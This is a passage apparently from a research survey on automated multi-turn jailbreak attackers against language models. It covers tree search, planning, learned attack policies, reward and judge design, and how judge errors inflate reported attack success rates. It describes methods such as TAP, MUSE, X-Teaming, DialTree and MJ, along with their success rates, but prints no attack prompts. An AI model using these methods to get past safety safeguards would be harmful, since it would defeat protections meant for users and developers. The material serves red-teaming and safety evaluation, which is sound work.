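To compare messages by their consequences, a planner needs some idea of how the target would reply to each. It can send the messages to the target, or it can predict the replies with a model of the target. If it sends them, the number of queries grows quickly with the number of turns. With five candidate messages at each of three turns, and one sampled reply to each, examining every branch takes 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 queries.

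A simulator needs no queries until the planner has chosen an action, but its errors compound. If it predicts the right kind of reply 80% of the time each turn, it gets all three of three turns right only about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). Inaccurate predictions can still be useful if they rank the options correctly. In the toy model, the related question led to "engaged" with probability 0.6, and the two-step plan was better whenever that probability was above 0.1. A simulator that estimated it at 0.3 would be badly wrong but would still recommend the right plan.

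The hierarchical attacker doesn't need a simulator because it learns from earlier exchanges. Its value function learned from the results of about 10,000 messages and replies during training, which are not included in the five-turn limit at test time. The function predicts how well a conversation will go, but not what the target will write. During training, the writer drafts several messages, and the system usually sends the one with the highest estimated value.

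Other attackers use something that only resembles a prediction. The knowledge-driven attacker's plan includes an expected behaviour for each step, but the controller uses it to detect failure after the reply arrives, not to compare messages beforehand. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), the attacker doesn't have to forecast the simulated earlier turns because it writes them itself, and it can submit them all in a single query.

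### What the "world model" in Better Red Teaming does

In *Better Red Teaming via Searching with Large Language Model*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) claim to use a language model as a world model, which in reinforcement learning is a planner's internal simulator of its environment. Their system, BRT, has six style principles in three opposed pairs: concise and redundant, coherent and fragmented, precise and ambiguous. An action is an instruction that combines two of these principles. The world model, a fine-tuned Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, writes a new prompt from the current prompt and an action. Monte Carlo tree search, which gives more tries to branches that have scored well, selects which prompt to extend.

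Fine-tuning maximises

I(Y; A | X) + αB(Y),

where X is the original query, A the action and Y the text that the world model writes. The first term is the mutual information between action and text, meaning how much the text reveals about which action produced it once the query is known. It is zero if the model ignores the action. B(Y) measures diversity, using the overlap in word sequences between texts and the distance between their meanings. The weight α sets the balance. (The paper describes a higher α as favouring mutual information, but in the formula it favours diversity.)

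Mutual information is hard to compute exactly, so training uses an estimate. Part of the estimate compares a text's probability under the action that produced it with its average probability under all the sampled actions. Suppose two actions are sampled, and a text has probability 0.03 under its own action and 0.01 under the other. The average is 0.02, so the text contributes ln(0.03 / 0.02) = 0.41. If both actions made the text equally likely, it would contribute ln 1 = 0.

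This objective doesn't depend on the replies of the model under attack, so the world model could score very well without any information about what that model refuses. The tests of the world model don't measure whether it predicts refusals either. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4 and Claude 3 to check whether it followed its style instructions on ordinary, helpful requests, which it did in 71% to 94% of cases, depending on the combination of styles and on which model was checking. They don't report a test of its predictions, which would compare the predicted chance of a refusal for each new message with how often the target refused over repeated samples.

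The world model in BRT writes test cases. In planning terms, the state is a prompt, the action is a style instruction, and the transition is the rewriting of the prompt to follow that instruction. The world model does this rewriting rather than predicting it. The helper model in *RL-JACK* does much the same job. BRT gets information about the target only when it tries a prompt and a judge scores the result.

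BRT does plan in a narrower sense. It plans a series of edits to one prompt, rather than a conversation. A rewritten prompt that fails may still be worth keeping if a later rewrite of it works, and the search passes credit for the success back to the earlier rewrites. The claim that BRT simulates long-term outcomes is therefore true only of its own edits.

The results are now mainly of historical interest because the target models are old. BRT's ASR on a 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo was 45.1%. Chen and colleagues call this state of the art, although their table gives 45.6% for TAP, an earlier attacker that branches and prunes candidate prompts. BRT beat TAP on GPT-3.5 Turbo (60.0% against 55.6%) and Gemini Pro (57.6% against 54.0%).

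On Vicuna 7B, a small open model, BRT reached 90.0% with an average of 14.1 queries. Without the fine-tuning, it reached 51.8% with 25.4 queries, so a writer that follows its instructions and varies its output helps.

Chen and colleagues report that removing the tree search lowered the ASR to 0.0%. The loss of planning alone can't explain that result, because sending the harmful requests unchanged succeeds 20.0% of the time on the same model in the same paper. Whatever they removed, the rest of the system no longer worked as an attacker. A more useful comparison would keep the writer, choose the styles at random and allow the same number of queries.

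### Sparse and graded rewards

The simplest reward is 1 for a violation and 0 for everything else. It matches the tester's goal, but it is sparse. If one conversation in a thousand succeeds, an attacker needs a thousand conversations on average to get its first reward. Until then, every conversation scores 0, whether it was a near miss or a flat refusal.

Graded rewards guide the search. The knowledge-driven attacker's judge scores each turn from 1 to 10, and *ContextualJailbreak* uses a scale from 0 to 5. BRT gives at least 1 for a success and −1 for a failure. It adds 0.1 for trying a new prompt and a bonus for coherence, and subtracts typically 0.1 for every step down the tree. Before the bonuses, a success that earns the minimum of 1 is worth 0.9 after one step and 0.5 after five.

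A widely used scheme called StrongREJECT asks a judge whether the reply is a refusal and how specific and convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the formula as

z = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8,

where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, s is specificity and c is convincingness. A reply with s = 4 and c = 3 scores 0.625. With the threshold of 0.5 that Nguyen and colleagues use, a reply counts as a success if it isn't a refusal and the two ratings add up to at least 7.

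An attacker trained on a graded reward may collect points without getting closer to a violation. BRT's coherence bonus, for instance, depends on how similar the prompt and the reply are, so a reply that mostly repeats the prompt could earn it. A sparse reward carries the same risk if the judge makes mistakes.

### How search multiplies a judge's mistakes

Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, and an attacker collects 100 replies that are all harmless. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false success is

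1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%.

Although the judge is 99% accurate on these replies, the attacker would still report a success on most goals. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that with 50 replies, it would report a success on 39.5% of goals.

The formula assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent. If they all fell on 5% of the goals, where the judge wrongly flagged one reply in five, the average rate would still be 1%, but only about 5% of goals would end in a false success. A search can also produce more false successes than the formula predicts, because an attacker that follows the judge's score will move toward the kinds of reply the judge wrongly flags.

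False alarms distort results more when the target is safer. Suppose each message has a 0.1% chance of producing a real violation, and the judge catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies. It flags 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999 = 1.08% of replies. Over 100 messages, the attacker reports an attack success rate of 66%, while the true chance of at least one violation is 9.5%. Only 7% of flagged replies are real violations. With the same judge and a weak target that produces a violation 10% of the time, about 90% of flagged replies would be real violations. If the attack program stops at the first flag, a false alarm can also prevent it from finding a real violation a few messages later.

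Missed violations are less serious under search, because the attacker gets more chances. A judge that misses a quarter of all violations will miss three independent ones in a row less than 2% of the time.

Nguyen and colleagues ran an experiment close to this calculation. They sent each of 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times without a jailbreak. A judge that looks for refusal phrases counted a success on 100% of the requests, a trained classifier on 80%, and a language model using the StrongREJECT criteria on 50%. One author read the replies informally and estimated about 42%. In their main benchmark, which used a single reply to each unmodified request, all three judges had reported a 0% success rate for this model. Repetition did produce real violations, but the refusal-phrase judge counted successes on more than twice as many requests as the author did.

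### Judges compared with human labels

A judge's error rate depends heavily on which replies people label. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judges on two human-labelled sets of 400 and 330 replies. The best, JADES, splits each request into smaller questions and scores each answer. It agreed with the human labels 92.3% and 95.2% of the time, and wrongly flagged 5.8% and 3.9% of unsuccessful replies. StrongREJECT came second, agreeing 89.5% and 93.0% of the time. The judge from JailbreakBench, which gives a single overall verdict, agreed 85.5% of the time on the smaller set, but more than a third of the replies it flagged there were not successes. The study is a single-author preprint, and the team behind JADES built one of the two sets, although JADES also did best on the other.

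These are good results for single replies. They are less reassuring for a search, since a false-positive rate of 3.9% produces at least one false success in 20 independent harmless replies 55% of the time. (Plain refusals are probably easier to judge than the replies in that set, which left them out, so the rate in a real search may be lower.)

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reaches a much bleaker conclusion, that four judges did little better than chance on a subset of human-labelled replies with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones. One of them, JailJudge, scored between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack, at ranking harmful replies from Llama 3.1 8B above harmless ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The paper's 6,642 human labels cover replies from five attack methods on four open models. People labelled only replies that a different judge, StrongREJECT's, had flagged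 as harmful.

The two studies are compatible because the near-chance result applies only to replies that remained after screening. Screening removes the plain refusals that every judge classifies correctly and leaves the replies that one judge had already misclassified or that were really harmful. Those remaining replies also determine the ASR after a long search, so the near-chance result is arguably the more relevant one for planning attackers.

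The paper doesn't give a usable figure for StrongREJECT's precision because its numbers conflict. It reports 1,437 harmful replies and says they make up 78% of the total, but 1,437 is 22% of the 6,642 total.

Its results suggest that some attacks benefit from the judge's false alarms. Best-of-N, which sends up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of a request, had the highest reported ASR in one comparison but the lowest after a correction that multiplies the ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are real successes. This correction lowers the ASR too much when an attack gets many flagged replies for the same goal, since only one of them has to be real.

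Automatic judges can also miss harmful replies. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checked its judge against 600 human-labelled replies and found that it wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones but missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one annotator labelled 618 replies, mostly ones where the automatic grader had been inconsistent or had abstained, and found 494 violations, compared with 402 in the automatic labels.

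LlamaGuard supplies the hierarchical attacker's training reward. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark for multi-turn jailbreaks, found that LlamaGuard marks many harmless answers as unsafe. It agreed with people on 92.6% of replies from Llama 3.1 8B but on only 77% to 79% of replies from four other models. Llama 3.1 8B is one of the hierarchical attacker's main targets, so the reward may have been fairly accurate for that target. But the replies in *MultiBreak* weren't prompted by an attacker trained to raise LlamaGuard's score, and such training could steer an attacker toward replies that LlamaGuard misjudges.

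Attackers trained with LlamaGuard 3 also did better (75%) than one trained with another guard model, ShieldGemma (62%). Belaire and colleagues take this as a sign that better guard models train better attackers. The paper doesn't make clear whether LlamaGuard also judged the final results. If it did, the attackers trained with it may just have learned what it tends to rate as a success.

### Stricter rubrics, second judges and human checks

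A stricter definition of success removes the crudest errors. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. It scored 96.0% when any reply without a refusal phrase counted as a success, and 2.7% under the StrongREJECT criteria. On one of the three targets, 31 of the 50 final replies only translated the request back into English. The stricter criteria moved the attack from first place among eight to last. In MT-JailBench, a benchmark for multi-turn attacks, changing the judge also changed the ranking. But judges can't simply be ranked from lenient to strict. The trained classifier scored another attack, based on fiction, at 0%, while the StrongREJECT criteria scored it at 37.3%.

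Requiring a second judge to agree helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If each judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, and their errors are independent, both will flag the same harmless reply 0.01% of the time. Over 100 harmless replies, this lowers the chance of a false success from 63% to 1%. If the judges make the same mistakes, the chance stays at 63%.

The evidence on this is mixed. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a second grader agreed with the annotator on 77% of the replies where the first grader had abstained. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found goals where almost all its judges agreed and were wrong. When all the other judges were wrong, the remaining one was usually wrong too. Three of the judges were 51% to 59% accurate overall, but only 17% to 30% accurate in these cases.

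Nguyen and colleagues recommend using one judge to guide the attack and another to decide the result. This prevents the attacker from tuning itself to the final judge. The separation works best if the final judge evaluates only one selected reply per goal, because evaluating all 100 replies would give it 100 chances to make a mistake.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* also suggests collecting several flagged replies for each goal instead of stopping at the first. If each flagged reply has an independent 20% chance of being a real violation, the chance that at least one is real is 20% with one reply and 89% with ten. This method would fail if the judge made the same error on every reply to a goal, because the errors would not be independent.

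Human checks can require fairly little labeling if they concentrate on doubtful cases. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026), a study of attacks that use images, had a person label 250 replies, with extra replies drawn from just above and below the judge's threshold. The person and the judge agreed on 80%. Replacing the judge's labels with human ones would have shifted the attack success rate in the four test conditions by between −3.4 and +7.2 points, without changing the main conclusions about their order.

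For a planning attacker, the labelled sample should come from the replies that the search selected. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of best-of-N attacks, had human labels only for single attempts, not for replies picked out of many. A tester who just wants to prove that a fault exists can avoid most of these problems by having someone competent read the flagged replies until they find a real success. Comparing two attackers takes more work, because the judge's error rate may differ between the replies each search selects.

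## How planning attackers search

An attacker that has a state, a set of actions and a judge still has to decide how to allocate its messages. It can continue one conversation or open many, and it can drop a weak line of attack early or keep it in case it improves. The main search algorithms handle these choices differently, and each one misses different attacks.

### Trees that discard weak candidates

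Tree of Attacks with Pruning, or TAP, works on single prompts. Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, built it on an earlier attacker, PAIR, in which a language model keeps rewriting one prompt after seeing the target's replies. TAP turns this single chain into a tree. Each round has four steps:

1. The attacker model writes several variations of every prompt it has kept, with its past attempts in view.
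2. An evaluator model removes the variations that look unlikely to work, before the target sees them.
3. The target replies to the rest, and the evaluator scores the replies. A success ends the search.
4. If nothing has succeeded, the program keeps the highest-scoring prompts for the next round.

The maximum number of queries depends on the branching factor (variations per prompt), the width (prompts kept) and the depth (rounds). With a branching factor of 4, a width of 10 and a depth of 10, the first round sends up to 4 queries, the second up to 16 and each later round up to 40, for a total of 340. The search usually stops much sooner. On a set of requests from AdvBench, an early benchmark, TAP succeeded against GPT-4 on 90% of goals, using 28.8 queries on average. The best earlier method succeeded on 60%, using an average of 37.7 queries. Mehrotra and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge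 and also checked the replies by hand.

They then switched off parts of the algorithm. Without branching, when the attacker wrote only one variation per round, the attack success rate against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%. Without pruning, it stayed within 12 points of the full system's rate, but the search needed almost twice as many queries.

Pruning can go wrong in step 2, where the evaluator has to predict how the target will respond, and in step 4, where it ranks each prompt on a single reply. A prompt that works 20% of the time will fail on a single try four times out of five, and TAP may then discard it for good.

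TAP's success rates also depend heavily on the test. Mehrotra and colleagues report 94% on GPT-4o. Guo and colleagues got 20% on the same model when they ran TAP on HarmBench goals, with one attempt per goal, and counted only the highest harmfulness rating as a success. Their TAP runs averaged around 40 queries, so a shortage of queries probably doesn't explain the gap.

### Monte Carlo tree search

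TAP never goes back to a prompt it has discarded. Monte Carlo tree search, which became well known through programs that play Go, keeps every branch and decides on each pass which one deserves the next try. A pass has four phases:

1. Selection: starting at the root, the program moves down the tree, using a fixed rule to choose an action at each state, until it reaches the edge of what it has explored.
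2. Expansion: it tries a new action there and adds the resulting state to the tree.
3. Simulation: it plays on from the new state to the end, often with random actions, to see how things turn out.
4. Back-up: it adds the result to the running average of every action on the path.

The usual selection rule picks the action with the highest value of

Q + c × √(ln N / n),

where Q is the action's average reward so far, n is the number of times the program has tried it, and N is the number of visits to the state. The second term is a bonus for actions with few tries, and the constant c sets its size. An untried action has n = 0 and an infinite bonus, so the program tries everything on its list once before it repeats anything.

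The toy model shows how much depends on c. Suppose that the program has visited the "ordinary" state 20 times, with these results:

| Action | n | Q | Score with c = 0.1 | Score with c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a related question | 14 | 0.10 | 0.146 | 0.331 |
| Ask directly | 6 | 0.02 | 0.091 | 0.373 |

With c = 0.1 the program picks the related question again. With c = 0.5 it returns to the direct request, because six tries are too few to rule it out. The choice changes at a c of about 0.33. (Averages like these need graded rewards. If each try scored 0 or 1, six tries could only average 0, 1/6, 2/6 and so on.)

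In Go, simulation takes only computing time. A jailbreak attacker usually simulates by talking to the target, so each simulation is a real attack. Under the toy model's probabilities, 14 passes through the related question and 6 direct requests have an 85% chance of producing at least one violation (1 − 0.88¹⁴ × 0.98⁶). A tester who needs only one violation will usually have it before the averages show which opening is better. The averages are more useful to someone who wants to know where in a conversation the target becomes unsafe. Some developers have also used the search to produce safety training data.

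### Search as a source of safety data

*MUSE* (Yan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses this search for both an attack and a defence. In the attack's tree, each node is a transcript and each edge is one of three kinds of conversational move: broadening the topic, splitting it into parts, or changing the perspective of the question. A language model turns the chosen move into a message.

After every new exchange, the program also puts the original request to the target in a copy of the conversation and has the judge score the reply. It then discards the copy, so a refusal there doesn't affect the main conversation. In the toy model, this would mean trying the direct request from every state the conversation reaches without the risk of ending up in "refused". Each new turn therefore takes two target replies instead of one. Moving down the existing tree takes no new replies, because the program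 has stored the transcripts.

On HarmBench, with GPT-4o as the judge, the attack's success rate averaged 37.8% across five target models, compared with 20.9% for ActorAttack, the strongest earlier multi-turn method in the comparison. The rate ranged from 6.0% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 78.5% on Qwen2.5 7B, and was 24.0% on GPT-4o. In a manual check, the judge was correct 88.8% of the time.

Yan and colleagues write that their attack succeeds twice as often as the best baseline on GPT-4o and six times as often on Claude 3.5. The first ratio comes from JailbreakBench (16% against 8%) and the second from HarmBench (6% against 1%). On HarmBench, the attack's lead on GPT-4o was only 24.0% to 19.5%.

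In a separate test on Llama 3 8B, removing any one of the three kinds of move lowered the ASR on HarmBench from about 36% to between 29% and 31%. Every version used the tree search, so the result supports having varied moves but can't show whether the selection rule beats choosing moves at random.

For the defence, Yan and colleagues collect the replies that ended in a violation, plus the replies at earlier turns whose average reward Q was above a threshold. The target writes a safer version of each reply, and they train it to prefer that version. The search therefore provides an estimate of which harmless-looking turn made the later violation likely, which a list of successful attacks would lack.

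The training data came from attacks on Llama 3 8B. Training on it cut the attack's success rate against that model from 36.0% to 1.5%, while standard preference training cut it to 3.5%. The gain carried over only partly to Qwen2.5 7B, where the rate fell from 78.5% to 47.5%. Training also slightly lowered Llama 3 8B's score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness in conversation, from 7.14 to 6.71.

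Huang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LLaVAShield*, searched over conversations that mix text and images to generate training data for a moderation model that checks both sides of such a conversation. They selected actions with PUCT, a variant of UCT that scales the exploration bonus by a prior estimate of how promising an action is. Simulations are short, with the attacker playing at most a fixed number of further turns from a new state. The reward is the judge's last score s, from 1 to 5, rescaled to (s − 1)/4. A simulation that ends at a score of 4 earns 0.75, whereas the reward in MUSE is always 0 or 1.

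The search started from 348 harmful intents and attacked GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-72B. After filtering, 756 unsafe dialogues remained, which human annotators then labelled. The average of about 2.2 dialogues per intent isn't a success rate, because Huang and colleagues deliberately kept several routes to the same intent. GPT-4o judged both models' replies during the search, including its own, so any harm it missed in its own replies would have earned a low reward, and the search would have moved away from it.

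### Searching over tokens

The same algorithm can work on single tokens. *Kov* (Moss, 2024) uses it to look for an eight-token suffix that makes a target model comply with a harmful request. Methods of this kind use gradients, which measure how a small change in each token would affect the model's output, but attackers can't get them from a closed model. *Kov* therefore runs one tree search inside another. The inner search works on Vicuna 7B, an open model, and looks several token replacements ahead. The outer search sends the resulting suffixes to the target and uses the replies to decide which branch to extend. It also uses Vicuna's estimate of how promising each new state is in place of the simulation phase, so it needed only ten queries to the target.

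On Vicuna itself, looking ahead found suffixes that scored better on the search's own objective than those found by the same method without a tree. The evidence on closed models is thin. On five goals from AdvBench, *Kov* succeeded on all five against GPT-3.5, while an existing method without tree search succeeded on four and the plain requests without a suffix succeeded on three. Every method failed on the November 2023 version of GPT-4. Moss suggests that newer models may be more robust to token-level attacks.

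The reward is also odd for this purpose. It averages eleven scores from OpenAI's moderation system, one for each category of harm. A reply that scores 1 in one category and 0 in the other ten earns only 0.09, so the search favours replies that are somewhat offensive in many ways over one that is dangerous in a specific way. Moss chose the average to keep the search from jumping between categories.

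*Kov* can save queries only when Vicuna resembles the target. If a suffix works on the target but not on Vicuna, the inner search is not guided toward it.

### Plans for whole conversations

A tree search builds a conversation one move at a time. *X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) instead has a language model write complete plans before the first message. Each plan contains a persona, a context, an overall approach and an outline of the turns. The planner writes them in batches of ten, with access to the earlier batches so that it can avoid repetition.

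A second model then carries out each plan, with up to seven turns in the main experiments. A judge scores every reply from 1 to 5. If the score stays level or rises, the conversation moves to the next step. If the score falls, an optimiser rewrites the message up to four times to try to raise it again. When a plan runs out before the turn limit, the planner extends it using the conversation so far but keeps the persona and the context.

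These rules don't handle a target that refuses every message outright. The score stays at 1 instead of falling, so the optimiser never starts, and the attacker continues with an outline that isn't working. The planner can later change the remaining steps but not the plan's premise. If the target rejects that premise, the attacker needs another plan, so the number of plans matters a great deal.

It also determines how many messages the attack sends. A failed plan takes at least seven messages, and up to about thirty if the optimiser tests its rewrites on the target. Rahman and colleagues settled on ten plans per goal after tuning experiments, so a goal on which every plan fails takes roughly 70 to 300 messages. An extended version with 50 plans of ten turns each sends at least 500 messages if every plan fails.

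On HarmBench, with GPT-4o as the judge and only a score of 5 counting as success, *X-Teaming* reached attack success rates of 94.3% on GPT-4o, 98.1% on DeepSeek V3 and 85.5% on Llama 3 8B. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its extended version reached 67.9%, barely above the 66.5% listed for ActorAttack. Guo and colleagues later ran *X-Teaming* with one attempt per goal, using the same judge and again requiring the top score. It reached 48.0% on GPT-4o and 34.0% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, down from 94.3% and 87.4%. Fewer attempts probably explain most of the difference.

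Rahman and colleagues varied the number of plans used to attack a version of Llama 3 8B that had extra training against multi-turn attacks. The ASR rose from 70.7% with 10 plans to 97.6% with 40, and was the same with 50. They conclude that variety matters up to a point. But these percentages are consistent with a test set of 41 goals, in which case 97.6% would leave one goal unsolved and the ASR could hardly rise further. The increase may also come as much from more attempts as from more varied ones.

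*X-Teaming*'s plans differ from one another more than ActorAttack's do. On a diversity score based on how far apart texts are in meaning, its plans averaged 0.702 and ActorAttack's averaged 0.278. The gap was smaller for the messages sent to the target, at 0.466 and 0.288. Plans and messages are different kinds of text, so comparing their scores is rough, but some of the variety in *X-Teaming*'s plans seems to disappear when another model carries them out.

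### Policies that learn from trees of dialogue

The attackers described so far search afresh for every goal. DialTree, which Guo and colleagues built, does its searching during training and then relies on what it has learned. For each training goal, the attacker model writes four candidate messages at every turn. The training target replies to each, and each reply starts a new branch. Five turns would give 4⁵ = 1,024 conversations per goal, so three rules cut the tree back:

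- The program drops a branch if the attacker's output is malformed, meaning that it lacks either the private reasoning or the message to the target.
- It drops a branch if a classifier finds that the conversation has left the topic of the goal.
- If too many branches remain at one turn, it keeps a random selection.

A conversation that survives gets a reward of 1 if a safety classifier flags any of the target's replies, and 0 if not. The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then scores each conversation relative to the others for the same goal as (R − μ)/σ, where R is the conversation's reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If 8 of 32 conversations succeed, each success scores +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training makes the messages in the successful conversations more likely and those in the failed ones less likely.

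At test time, the attacker holds a single conversation of at most five turns, with no tree. On 200 HarmBench goals, with GPT-4o as the judge and only the top score counted as success, it averaged an 81.5% success rate across twelve targets. *X-Teaming* came second with 37.3%. DialTree's lowest result was 53.5%, on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and it reached 71% on Claude 4 Sonnet. Five messages per goal is a very small budget, but that excludes training. With 500 training goals and groups of 32, a single pass through the goals can take up to 16,000 conversations. All of them are with a small open model that takes little compute to query, and no provider can block the attacker.

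Guo and colleagues also trained smaller versions to see what the tree contributes. On three targets, training on trees gave an ASR 9.8 points higher on average than training on separate conversations with the same filters for format and topic. Removing those two filters from the tree version lowered its ASR by 25 points. Raising the turn limit increased ASR up to five turns, but a limit of seven did slightly worse than five. They suspect that a single reward at the end gives too little guidance over seven turns.

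Of the test conversations, 26.1% had a top-scoring violation at the first turn, and 60% had one by the fourth. The later turns matter, but a good part of what the policy learned is how to write a strong opening message.

During training, the attacker unexpectedly began to lose the output format it had learned beforehand. About 60% of conversations early in training scored below their group's average, and GRPO made everything in them less likely, including the markers that separate the attacker's reasoning from its message. Within 40 training steps, almost every conversation contained malformed output, and the reward collapsed. Guo and colleagues then left the markers out of the update whenever a conversation scored below average, which kept the share of malformed conversations under 50% for most of training.

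### Credit for a message that pays off later

The lost format is an example of the credit assignment problem in reinforcement learning, which is the difficulty of working out which actions caused a result. DialTree gives every message in a conversation the same score. If the third message caused the success, the first two get equal credit, and so does any text the attacker wrote that made no difference.

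*MJ*, from July 2026, examines this problem for attackers that receive a reward at every turn. A small example with invented rewards shows what goes wrong. Two conversations have the same goal and two turns each:

| Conversation | Reward at turn 1 | Reward at turn 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In a group of two, the formula (R − μ)/σ gives +1 to the higher total and −1 to the lower, so both of A's messages get +1 and both of B's get −1. Training therefore encourages A's second message, which earned nothing, and discourages B's second message, which earned 0.5. The mistake comes from crediting a message with reward that the attacker earned before sending it.

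The remedy in *MJ* is to score each turn separately and count only what comes at that turn or later. One version adds two parts,

credit at turn t = Iₜ + αFₜ,

where Iₜ compares the reward at turn t with the group's rewards at that turn, Fₜ does the same for the sum of all later rewards, and α sets the weight of the future. In the example, A's second message now gets −1 and B's gets +1. The opening messages depend on α. With α = 0, B's opening gets −1 because it earned nothing by itself. With α = 1 it gets 0, because the later success makes up for the poor start. A second version, called dynamic weighting, compares the total from turn t onward with the group's, which sets the balance between present and future automatically.

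This follows the value equation in crediting an action for the position it leads to, but the estimate is rough. At turn 2 the method compares messages that follow different openings, so B's second message may have done well only because of B's first. DialTree handles this better in one respect, because its trees let the attacker try several messages from the same transcript. Branches also share their early turns, so a shared opening receives roughly the average credit of all the conversations that start with it.

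*MJ* reports an average ASR of 98.3% with dynamic weighting and 97.9% with α = 1. The test used four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and three sets of goals, with HarmBench's classifier as the judge. The attacker had up to three conversations of five turns for each goal, or 15 messages at most. SEMA, the best earlier method, scored 86.6%. Part of the lead comes from the newer base model, since *MJ*'s attacker ran on Qwen3 4B and SEMA ran on Qwen2.5 3B. With Qwen2.5, the two versions of *MJ*'s attacker average 89.1% and 92.9%.

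A cleaner comparison changes only the credit rule, replacing dynamic weighting with equal credit for every turn, based on the reward at the last turn. With one conversation per goal, dynamic weighting scored 87.8% on the training target and 88.7% on three other models, against 84.1% and 84.2% for equal credit. With three conversations per goal, dynamic weighting scored 96.8% and 96.6%, against 97.2% and 95.5% for equal credit. Dynamic weighting made each conversation somewhat more reliable, but two more attempts nearly eliminated its advantage.

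Another test varies how much weight the attackers give to future outcomes. All four attackers in the table below trained against Llama 3.1 8B. The figures are averages over the three sets of goals, with three conversations per goal.

| Credit rule | Llama 3.1 8B | Three other small models | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present only (α = 0) | 90.6% | 87.9% | 28.8% |
| α = 0.5 | 95.9% | 96.6% | 29.1% |
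| α = 1 | 97.3% | 98.1% | 21.5% |
| Dynamic weighting | 97.8% | 98.4% | 14.2% |

Giving messages credit for later turns helps on the first four models. This is the most direct evidence in this group of papers that an attacker gains from valuing messages that only prepare for later ones. On GPT-OSS-20B, the hardest target, dynamic weighting does only half as well as the rule that ignores later turns, although it is the best rule on the other models. *MJ* doesn't explain why, but the rules that work better elsewhere may fit the attacker more closely to Llama's particular weaknesses.

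Even if an attacker is given credit for future results, most successes come early. When the dynamically weighted attacker succeeded, the first violation came at turn 1.67 on average, compared with 3.06 for SEMA.

### What each search leaves out

Pruning removes branches before their outcomes are known, and it is riskiest for the messages that planning is supposed to find. In the toy model, the related question never produces a violation on its own, so a filter that keeps only high-scoring or clearly on-topic messages could remove it and lose the better route. DialTree's topic filter raised the ASR by 3.5 to 10 points on the three models tested, so on average it removes more bad branches than good ones. To find out how many good branches it removes, researchers would have to continue a sample of the discarded branches to the end.

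Monte Carlo tree search doesn't discard anything for good, but with a limited budget the effect can be similar. In the toy example with c = 0.1, if the two averages stay at 0.10 and 0.02, the program won't try the direct request again until about the 236th visit. A tester can at least see this, because the tree records how often the program has tried each action. A tester can also see which branches were pruned if the program logs them.

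Plans that a model never writes leave no such record. The bonus for untried actions can't lead the search to them, because it applies only to actions already on the list. In *X-Teaming* the list comes from GPT-4o, so an approach that GPT-4o wouldn't generate, or would refuse to write, isn't listed and has no visit count. The list of moves in MUSE has the same limit, but it is short enough for a reader to see what kinds of move are missing.

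A trained policy is the hardest to inspect, because its omissions are spread across the probabilities of every message it might write. DialTree learned which messages to avoid by attacking one model with a billion parameters. Training makes a message less likely if it fails on that model, even if it would work on a larger one.

*MJ* gives some idea of how much a policy can miss in this way. The dynamically weighted attacker trained against Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on only 14.2% of goals against GPT-OSS-20B. An attacker trained from the same base model, with the same method and number of steps, but against GPT-OSS-20B itself, succeeded on 91.2%. Both attackers were limited to 15 messages per goal, so the first one missed attacks that were available to it for most of the goals.

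## Whether planning adds anything beyond more attempts

A planning attacker usually sends more messages than a simple one, so the plan may contribute little to its higher attack success rate (ASR). Li and colleagues compare two explanations for why multi-turn attacks succeed: how the attacker arranges its messages (the organization hypothesis), or the volume of conversation regardless of arrangement (the accumulation hypothesis).

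Accumulation includes both additional attempts and additional context, which an experiment can separate. Repeating a request ten times in one conversation adds both, while making it once in each of ten new conversations adds only attempts.

### Twenty messages in the toy model

In the toy model, a direct request succeeds 2% of the time and a two-step conversation 12% of the time. With a budget of 20 messages, an attacker can make 20 direct requests or hold ten two-step conversations. The chance of at least one violation is

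- 1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33% for the direct requests;
- 1 − 0.88¹⁰ = 72% for the two-step conversations.

The plan still wins, but its advantage has shrunk from sixfold to about twofold. (This is slightly unfair to the plan. Four in ten of its conversations end after the first message, and an attacker who spends the saved messages on new conversations succeeds about 80% of the time.)

Resampling the direct request wins once its success rate p is high enough that (1 − p)² falls below 0.88, which happens at p = 1 − √0.88, or about 6.2%. More generally, a plan of k messages that succeeds with probability q per conversation breaks even with a direct request that succeeds with probability

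1 − (1 − q)^(1/k),

which is a little more than q/k. A five-message plan with the same 12% success rate would lose to any direct request that works more than 2.5% of the time. Comparing success per conversation therefore flatters long plans.

The calculation also treats all goals as equally hard. Suppose instead that a direct request works 4% of the time on half of the goals and never on the others. The average is still 2%, but 20 requests per goal would succeed on about 28% of goals, and more requests could never raise that above 50%. A plan that works on the other half would add successes that repetition can't, even if it were an inefficient way to attack the easier half.

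### Staged conversations against persistence

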